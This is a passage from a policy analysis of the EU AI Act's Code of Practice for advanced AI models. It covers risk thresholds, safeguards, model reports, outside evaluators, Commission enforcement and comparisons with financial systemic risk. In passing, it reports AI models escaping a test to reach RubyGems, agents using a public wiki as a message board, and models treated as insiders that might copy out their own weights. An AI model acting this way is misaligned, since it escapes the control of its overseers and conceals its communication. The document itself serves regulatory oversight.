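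The alert threshold is the closest of these designs to what the Code means by a safety margin, because it prompts action before the model reaches the dangerous level. A numerical limit is the easiest for an outsider to check, but it is reliable only if the underlying test is. A model can score well on a benchmark that measures how often it refuses harmful requests and still help an attacker who rewords the request.

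Using numbers does not always settle disagreements either. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. Anthropic and Cotra apply the same definition, but part of it depends on whether automation plausibly caused the speed-up.

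Anthropic's policy also allows the company to justify going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, meaning that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Suppose two providers each sell a model that raises the port attackers' success rate to 3%. Each can argue that its own model adds no risk because criminals could use the other's. Both would then report an added loss of zero, even though the ports lose an extra €100 million a year. To limit this danger, Anthropic promises to describe the absolute risk as well, and requires approval from its board and an oversight trust when a decision relies heavily on this argument. Under the Code, a provider judges whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, but this wording leaves it unclear how far the provider may rely on the risk from competitors' models to justify its own.

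### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 covers safeguards in the model and around it. A provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or open access in stages. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the provider releases the model. In the port example, the added loss may return to €100 million if the provider publishes the weights.

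The figure of 80% needs evidence. The Code requires signatories to assess how well their safeguards work, how often people have got round them, and how likely they are to weaken in future. The more a decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this assessment must be. But testing covers only the attacks that the testers thought of.

Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. The port's own security staff may want to ask the model to find the same flaws the criminals are looking for. The Code encourages precise methods that block the harmful use and preserve the beneficial one. Anthropic handles a similar problem in biology by exempting trusted users from some of its filters. Attackers can try to exploit such exemptions by posing as trusted users.

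Commitment 6 deals with theft of the model's weights. The provider specifies which types of attacker it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, which under the Code include AI models that might copy themselves out of the provider's systems. The required measures include encryption, a register of every copy of the weights and strict limits on who can access them.

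A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. When a developer publishes the weights of a more capable model, more of the industry's older models may become exempt, although the separate cybersecurity duty in Article 55 still applies.

### The report to the AI Office

Before placing the model on the market, the provider sets out its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report under Commitment 7. The report describes the model and the results of the analysis, and explains in detail why the risks are acceptable. It compares the risks with and without safeguards and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see more than the scores. It also outlines how the provider plans to develop the model over the next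 six months.

One of the most useful requirements is for the provider to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the port model, these are the values in the last column of the table. If more than 125 groups start attacking ports, or if a published trick cuts the safeguard's effect to below 50%, the risk is no longer acceptable by the provider's own reasoning.

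The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version without delay. The provider can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report, so a flaw in the reasoning may be found only when people are already using the model.

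### When the cycle starts again

The provider must complete the full cycle before release and repeat it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been seriously undermined. According to Samwald and colleagues, such grounds include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come about;
- the model has changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
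- people use the model differently or build it into different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better test methods have appeared, or the old tests have turned out to be misleading.

If the provider changes the model in a way that triggers a new cycle, it has to finish that cycle before customers get the new version. If the trigger is a change in the outside world, the provider has to finish the cycle within "a reasonable amount of time".

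The provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It does not have to do so for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed, that a more capable model will replace within a month, or that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

This last category spares providers from repeating work for a model that adds no danger. For example, the provider of the port model might later release a smaller, cheaper version. The provider may compare the new model with a safe reference model, here the original, if the new model creates no materially different scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and has no other known difference that is likely to increase the risk materially.

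The provider must still assess the new model, but it does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The rule is reasonable for a cut-down version of a well-studied model, but riskier when the reference model is one of the oldest. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been through the Code's cycle, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. The rule also seems to allow chains, in which a model that qualified as similarly safe becomes the reference for the next. Each increase in capability might then pass because it is small and harmless, while the last model in the chain could differ a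 good deal from the only one that outsiders tested.

A difference in the number of users can cause the same problem. If the cheap version attracts ten times as many users as the original, it may pose a larger risk to the EU even if it scores lower on every benchmark. The benchmark comparison will not show this, but the third condition could cover it, because the Code includes the number of users among the sources of risk.

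### How good are the measurements?

Estimating, judging and reducing a risk all depend on tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public index for the Code's four specified risks. The team selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models on them. Because models may have seen the published questions during training, the score excludes answers to the original items. It uses four altered versions of each item and a staged scenario in which the model works with documents under pressure to finish a task.

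The providers' overall scores on the index ranged from 17.9 out of 100 for Mistral to 73.5 for Anthropic, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. When the index counted only each model's worst response to an item, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

Part of that fall would occur even in a model with no special weakness. A model that responds safely to each of the five versions 90% of the time, independently, responds safely to all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a drop of 31 points. But the lower figure applies when an attacker can rephrase a request five times, so a provider that reports only averages will overrate its safeguards.

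The result also depends on how much weight the index gives to a model's capabilities. It combines the two as

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c a measure of general capability and w a weight between 0 and 1. Take a strong, cautious model with s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak, careless one with s = 50 and c = 10. With w at 0, the strong model leads by 80 to 50. With w at 0.5, the weak one leads by 67 to 57. Both rankings are defensible, since a careless model that can do little may be less dangerous than a careful one that can do a great deal.

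Emmerson and colleagues used two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to grade responses on benchmarks with no fixed answer. The models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human checker judged that 83% of the sampled alterations still tested the original harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation. The two companies that supplied the graders also ranked highest. They may well deserve this, but Kim and colleagues found that models overrate others from the same company, which is a reason to repeat the grading with different models.

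The index would be of limited use for the port calculation. It can show that one model helps with dangerous requests more often than another, but not whether criminals' success rate rises to 3% or to 5%. People who read such scores may not notice this limitation. Of 21 volunteers who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

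Models are also outgrowing capability tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon of the best models roughly triples in the six months between two model reports. The 27-hour figure does not show that models have crossed METR's sample cyber tier of eight hours, because that tier concerns hacking specifically, but models may soon reach a tier of that kind.

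Longer tasks are harder to use as a benchmark. A human expert needs more than three working days for one attempt at a 27-hour task, and for some tasks no human attempt succeeds, so researchers have to estimate the time. Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A provider that tests only what a computer can check may therefore overestimate its model's ability at work that requires judgement, such as planning a long attack.

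Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a similar doubt about horizons. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Port networks, like offices, are messier than test environments, but attackers can choose their targets and may look for the port whose network most resembles a test.

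### Do the numbers give false precision?

A critic could object that the port estimate of €20 million is a product of guesses. The test scores behind it can rank models but don't show how much more dangerous one is than another, and no fixed rule converts a score into a rate of successful attacks. The plausible range ran from €250,000 to €2.7 billion, but someone reading the report may see only the final figure. A company that wants to release a model can also adjust its inputs until the estimate falls below the limit, which is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

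A provider that rates a risk as "moderate" makes the same guesses as one that gives numbers, but doesn't disclose them, so nobody else can correct them. For example, if the provider states that 50 groups attack ports each year, a police analyst can object that the number is 150, and anyone can work out that the higher number would reverse the provider's decision.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how METR's results change if the time each task takes a human is not known precisely. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a provider that defines a tier in hours, an error of that size would move the estimated crossing date about four months earlier or later (log₂ 2.3 × a doubling time of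 3.6 months). The provider can include this error in its safety margin because METR's estimate is a number rather than a description such as "fast".

Evidence can correct estimates of some risks more easily than others. Ports, insurers and police have records of cyberattacks, so a baseline of, say, 2% can at least be corrected. No such records exist of people losing control of an advanced AI model on a large scale, so a precise probability would mostly reflect its author's opinion. A provider does better to give a wide range for such a risk and explain which observations would change its estimate.

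Checking an estimate also requires access to the evidence behind it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had biased its results by using stronger human experts on harder tasks, because only METR has the necessary data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. The AI Office has better access, because the Code allows redactions in its copy of a model report only where national security law requires them. The public does not have the same access, since signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

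The AI Office may struggle to compare providers' risk estimates because the Code lets them take the form of a word, a matrix or a range of probabilities and losses. If one provider reports the danger to ports as "moderate" and another reports it as €20 million a year, the AI Office cannot add the two estimates together.

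## Who assesses: providers, outside evaluators and the Commission

The provider has already tested the model and judged its risks acceptable by the time the AI Office reads the model report, and outside evaluators have usually checked part of that work. The Commission can then ask questions, run its own tests, demand changes and impose fines, but in most cases the model is already available to the public.

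### Inside the provider

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who at the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's legal commentary *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four responsibilities that signatories must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

At the company whose model could help criminals attack ports, the head of research might own the risk, which means managing it and dealing with any serious incident. A chief risk officer would support and monitor the work, for example by asking why the estimate assumes only 50 criminal groups. An internal auditor would provide assurance by checking that the procedures work and that staff follow them. A board committee would oversee the whole process.

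The Code presumes that a signatory meets this part of the commitment if it divides the work roughly this way. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research, product development or any other business that creates the risk. Otherwise the person who wants to release the model could also check the case for releasing it. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single board member.

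Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to wait behind the product team for processors may not finish its tests before the release date. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy "risk culture". The Code lists signs of such a culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and a promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about a systemic risk.

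The commentary concentrates on the four responsibilities because providers most need clarification on them, and it gives providers a checklist. It draws on two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (interpreting a rule so that it has a practical effect). These can conflict. Proportionality favours letting a company with 60 employees combine roles, but *effet utile* counts against a structure in which the risk officer reports to the head of research.

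Good structure does not guarantee that a warning reaches the right person, as OpenAI found before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if a company assigns the four responsibilities well, most of the people who hold them work for that company, which profits from the release.

### Outside evaluators

The Code therefore requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test the model too. These evaluators must be experts in the relevant risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

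A signatory may skip the outside evaluation before release if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much to allow, so a provider could make a token adjustment and release the model.

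The second exemption matters because few organisations can test, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If several providers release models in the same month, they may compete for the same experts.

The AI Office has been working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested changes to how it would score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its position is provisional.

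Financial independence is difficult when the provider pays for the test. An evaluator that earns €3 million of its €5 million annual income from one provider has a reason to keep that client happy. A score could reveal this dependence, but it would not prevent a provider from choosing an evaluator whose methods suit it. Suppose three of five qualified evaluators use methods that would expose a particular flaw. A provider that knows their methods can hire one of the other two, and the report will truthfully state that an independent expert found nothing. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluator itself, or by paying for the test from a fund that all providers pay into.

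### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Even an independent evaluator can find only what its access allows. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's public models would not have seen the internal research model behind most of the July break-in, or the training records that showed how that model tended to behave.

The AI Office is now considering "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants*, which invites experts to a workshop in January 2027, defines it as giving qualified outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The call does not make such evaluations compulsory, and its questions show how much remains open:

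- whether evaluators should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals;
- who settles a dispute when they want to look at something outside the agreed scope;
- whether they may publish what access the provider refused;
- on what grounds the provider may delay or redact their findings, and for how long.

The last question has already come up, when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October study of the company. A report could at least specify what kind of evidence is missing and whether its absence affects the conclusions, an option mentioned in the call.

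Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. The AI Office suggests rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Rotation would reduce the familiarity that makes embedding useful, since a newcomer needs time to learn which of a company's thousands of records matter. Embedded evaluators also learn about one company in depth but hardly anything about the rest of the market, unless evaluators at different companies are allowed to compare notes. Providers would probably resist that because of their trade secrets.

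### The Commission's powers

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes most of the Commission's enforcement powers, and Article 90 provides for an alert that can trigger their use.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a dangerous model | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model belongs under Article 55 |
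| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at Union level |
| 93 | The Commission requests compliance, mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
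| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but does not oblige it to. The Commission can also act without one.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask providers for the documents that the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance, which limits what it can learn about the market. If the Commission asked every provider for a list of its bank customers, it could find out how far European banks depend on the same few models, but it would have to explain how each list helped to show whether that provider had complied. Another route is through the scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work, including watching for systemic risks at Union level.

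After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, so the provider cannot limit the evaluation to the evidence in its own report.

In the 2024 text, Article 93's general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but this condition does not apply to its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Read literally, Article 93 therefore lets the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to request a mitigation measure such as a better filter. A court would probably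 resolve this inconsistency by applying the principle of proportionality, which rules out a drastic measure where a milder one would do.

A provider can often avoid an order. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A recall would also achieve little once people have downloaded the model's weights.

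The maximum fine is

F = max(3% × T, €15 million)

where T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. Below €500 million the fixed amount applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it. Large companies may find the risk easier to bear. If the bigger company stood to gain €100 million by skipping a proper assessment and releasing its model a month early, the threat of the maximum fine would deter it only if it put the chance of paying at more than one in six.

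The Commission can also fine a provider that has created no danger if the provider gives it misleading answers or refuses it access to a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine, and it must take account of commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

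### What the Commission has done so far

Two days before the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after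 release.

In an interview with Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. Some accounts say that more than 30 companies received the first requests, but that figure refers to requests about copyright and training data. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, which may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the incidents, received theirs later.

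The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents became known. On 11 September a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. Cornelißen reports that news had emerged on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Those tests could alert the Commission to a problem, but it would still need an evaluation under Article 92 before it could request mitigation.

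Incident reports were also unreliable. OpenAI filed one after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but filed none after its models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report on the May incident. The duty to report already applied in May, but the power to fine did not, so a fine would probably depend on whether the breach continued after 2 August.

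In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, Constantin writes. The Commission later also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since the incidents, and whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk reported in November.

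The Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies, but these could slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc. So in its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had mainly used its power to request information.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism within the EU that enforcement is too slow and under-resourced. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the powers but needed political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

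The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan. If testing one model for the Code's four specified risks took five people 20 working days per risk, each model would require 400 person-days. At 220 working days a year, 36 people have 7,920 person-days, enough to test about 20 models a year if they did nothing else. If they spent half their time reading reports and following up incidents, they could test about ten. The unit can hire outside experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, so its capacity is not fixed. But the unit cannot repeat every provider's assessment, so it has to choose which ones to check, and it may never visit a provider whose report appears to be in order.

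Imposing a fine could take much longer than testing a model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. This would keep a provider from escaping a fine by drawing out an investigation, but the Commission could also fine a company for a model that nobody has used for years.

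### Can the powers reach a model in testing?

Soares quotes the Commission's position that the duty to assess and mitigate applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic had to assess the risks of the models they were testing, and a serious failure in testing could show that they had not done so properly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations gave Bloomberg a similar account. The main objection to this view is that the Act excludes research and testing.

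Even if the Commission is right about the duty, some of its powers are poorly suited to such a case. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that was never on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing on the market. Requests for information and fines are better suited, because both can concern what the company did or failed to do. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also sees a practical limit, because a provider can announce that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He thinks the Commission should instead focus on stopping the next incident, possibly by restricting models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed the problem.

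### Companies that make public choices

More staff would not answer Palumbo's objection, which is about the kind of decision that the law leaves to companies. He makes it about both the AI Act and the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, and it can be set out in steps:

1. The largest platforms and the most advanced models serve as infrastructure for society, and control over infrastructure brings political power as well as market power.
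2. The law asks their providers to protect values such as public security and civic discourse. These are politically contested and, unlike fundamental rights, are not legal concepts in their own right.
3. Providers must therefore balance constitutional interests against one another, and they decide which risks to reduce and how.
4. Nobody has a general theory of how digital technology damages social systems, so there is no agreed standard against which to verify those decisions.
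5. It follows that providers are doing something close to regulation, though under the Commission's supervision.

Suppose, for example, that before an election a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for manipulative propaganda and two million legitimate requests about politics. The provider can choose between two filters.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manipulative requests blocked | 95% | 80% |
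| Manipulative requests that get through | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 8% | 1% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 160,000 | 20,000 |

The strict filter stops 1,500 more pieces of propaganda but blocks 140,000 more legitimate requests, about 93 for each extra piece stopped. No test can show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. People who worry most about foreign interference will disagree with people who worry most about free speech. Democracies normally settle such disagreements through politics, but here an employee of the provider decides by choosing the filter's setting.

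The claim about infrastructure is the least secure, since Palumbo himself notes that there is no comprehensive research on whether models play this role. But the argument does not depend on it, because the employee would face the same choice if the chatbot were merely popular.

The claim about contested values is right about "society as a whole" but less so about public security. The EU treaties let member states restrict trade on grounds of public security, and the Court of Justice has interpreted the term for decades. Still, the Court's cases concern what a state may do to protect itself, so a company can learn little from them about how much risk it may create.

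Palumbo sees no indication in the Act that a provider must reduce every risk it identifies. The Code also leaves providers less freedom than this suggests, because signatories must at least reduce the risks they judge unacceptable. But they define "unacceptable" themselves, so they still make the contested choice of which risks to reduce.

Providers know far more about their models than any official does, as the incidents of 2026 showed, which is an argument for the current system. Providers can use that knowledge to fill in the table in the example, but it doesn't determine which column to choose. The EU could leave the measurements to providers and decide for itself how many legitimate requests it would allow to be blocked to stop one piece of propaganda. It would then have to set a figure for each of many harms and revise those figures as models changed, which may be why the legislators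 left the task to companies.

The Commission can also overrule a provider. It is better placed than a company to speak for the public, though voters do not elect it directly. This reply is fairly strong for weapons or cyberattacks, because almost everyone agrees on what to prevent and the Commission can check whether the safeguards work. It is weaker for the political filter, because the Commission would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern, and with 36 evaluators it will not examine many settings of this kind. Some people would also be more alarmed by a public authority telling chatbots how to discuss an election than by ten companies each choosing differently. Ten different choices at least leave voters an alternative, unless the companies all copy the same filter.

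Courts provide a further check, but mainly for providers. A company can challenge a measure the Commission imposes on it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the provider picks the lenient filter and the Commission does nothing, there is no decision to challenge. A voter who thinks the lenient filter let too much propaganda through, or whose legitimate question the strict filter blocked, could complain to the AI Office or perhaps sue the provider in a national court, where it would be hard to prove a personal loss.

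## Systemic risk in finance

Until 2008, most bank supervisors worked much as the AI Office does now. They examined firms one at a time, relied heavily on each bank's own risk estimates, and expected the financial system to be stable if each bank was sound. After the financial crisis proved them wrong, supervisors developed macroprudential tools, which address the stability of the whole financial system, not just the soundness of each firm.

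### What the term means

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk that a whole system will break down, not just some of its parts. The evidence of a breakdown is that most of the parts move together, for instance when banks fail in clusters. Under this definition, the failure of one bank is not systemic in itself, however large the bank.

EU law has a similar definition in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. Article 2(c), which Hacker and colleagues quote, refers to "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Under this definition, an assessor has to explain how the financial system would stop working and how that would hurt people outside it. Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead ties systemic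 risk to the capabilities of models and does not name a system that has to break down.

Hacker and colleagues consider systemic risk well defined in finance, but economists have been less satisfied with its definitions. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far but criticises the word "breakdown" as vague, questioning whether anyone could say precisely that the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, created a risk of a breakdown. Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, wants a definition that officials can apply to a particular firm, because it would limit which firms a government may bail out. VanHoose (2011), in *Systemic Risks and Macroprudential Bank Regulation*, still found no widespread agreement on a definition three years after the crisis.

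### How losses spread

Kaufman and Scott found that some writers use "systemic risk" for any shock big enough to hit most of the economy at once. Others use it for a chain reaction between banks that lend to each other, or for a "common shock", in which trouble at one bank makes people doubt similar banks.

In a chain reaction, a failing bank passes losses on to its lenders. Suppose Bank A fails while it owes Bank B €6 billion, and B recovers half. B's capital, the money its owners have at stake, must absorb the €3 billion loss. If B has only €2 billion of capital, it fails too and passes losses on to its own lenders. If it has €4 billion, it survives, though weakened, and the chain stops.

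Before 2008, the evidence suggested that such chains would be short. Kaufman and Scott cite a simulation of lending between US banks in early 1998. Even if lenders lost 40% of their money, an unusually high rate, the failure of the largest borrower would have brought down only two to six other banks, which held less than 1% of all bank assets. They also cite a congressional study of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, which failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. If creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, 27 of those banks would have become insolvent. If they had lost 10 cents, more than twice the actual loss, none would have.

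A common shock can spread without any loans between banks. When a bank fails because of bad property loans, investors look for other banks with similar loans. They cannot quickly tell which of these are insolvent, so they withdraw money from all of them and only later work out which are sound. Kaufman and Scott found this pattern more often than chain reactions, at least in the short term, but found little evidence that it had ruined sound banks.

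The third channel is forced sales, which pass a loss on to everyone who owns the same assets, including banks that never lent to the sellers. A bank with €100 billion of assets and €5 billion of capital, which must keep its assets at no more than 20 times its capital, loses €1 billion if prices fall by 1%. Its remaining €4 billion of capital supports only €80 billion of assets, so it has to sell €19 billion. If many banks do the same and their sales push prices down another 1%, its capital drops to €3.2 billion and it has to sell a further €15.2 billion.

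### Sound banks in a fragile system

In July 2007, Northern Rock announced a higher dividend, shortly after its supervisor had approved how it calculated its capital. In September, its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Most of its borrowers were still paying their mortgages, but the bank depended on raising money from investors in markets that had stopped functioning in August. Its accounts could not have shown how many other lenders depended on the same markets.

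Spreading risk can make every bank safer and the system more fragile. Suppose two banks, each with €5 billion of capital, lend in different regions. In a given year, the loans in each region have an 88% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing €8 billion and a 2% chance of losing €20 billion, independently of the other region. The banks then swap half their loans. If one region loses €8 billion and the other loses nothing, each bank loses €4 billion and survives. If one region loses €20 billion, each bank loses at least €10 billion and both fail.

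| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 12% | 5% |
| Chance that both fail | 1.4% | 5% |

A supervisor who examines either bank on its own will find that its risk has more than halved, even though the danger to the region's borrowers, who need at least one working bank, has more than tripled. Before 2008, financial firms around the world did something similar with American mortgages, packaging them into securities and selling these to one another.

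Some of the links were also hidden. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the ESRB's scientific committee, describes the case of the American insurer AIG, which had connections throughout the financial system. Most of AIG's exposures were invisible even to the firms that had contracts with it, because each firm could assess only its own contract. When AIG got into difficulties in 2008, those firms rushed to close their positions.

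Older studies of chain reactions traced losses on loans between banks, but much of the damage in the 2008 crisis came from falling asset prices and from investors who stopped lending. The crisis therefore does not refute the studies, though it shows that they measured the wrong channel.

### A score for the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the world's largest banks by how much harm their failure would cause. The score has five equally weighted categories.

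| Category | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | 20% | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |
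| Cross-border activity | 20% | Claims and liabilities abroad |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in its sample:

score = 10,000 × Σ wⱼ × (xⱼ / Xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the bank's amount for indicator j, Xⱼ the total for the sample and wⱼ the indicator's weight. Suppose a bank accounts for 2.5% of the sample's size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 4% of its substitutability, 1.5% of its complexity and 3% of its cross-border activity. The average is 2.6%, which gives a score of 260.

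A bank with a score of at least 130 counts as globally important and must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). The surcharge is 1% for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5% up to 329, 2% up to 429, 2.5% up to 529 and 3.5% up to 629. The example bank falls in the 1.5% band, so with risk-weighted assets of €600 billion it needs an extra €9 billion of capital.

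The score leaves out how likely the bank is to fail, because the surcharge is meant to reflect the harm to others. It also doesn't measure how fragile the system is. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change, since each bank's share would stay the same.

Two bank failures in March 2023 tested this approach. Credit Suisse was on the list, with a surcharge of 1%, and had reported capital of 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022. Customers withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. The score had correctly identified Credit Suisse as a bank whose failure would matter, but its capital did not stop the run. Silicon Valley Bank was much too small for the list, but US authorities guaranteed all its deposits under a systemic risk exception because customers were leaving similar banks. A common shock can start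 at a bank too small to be identified by a score based on market shares.

Banks can also lower their scores without becoming less important. The Committee has used year-end figures, so a bank can cut back certain activities for a few days in December and resume them in January. In 2024, the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

### A measure from market prices

VanHoose describes a shift from early measures of systemic risk, which used financial ratios for the whole economy, to measures for individual institutions. One of the best known is CoVaR, by the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank will not exceed with a given probability q:

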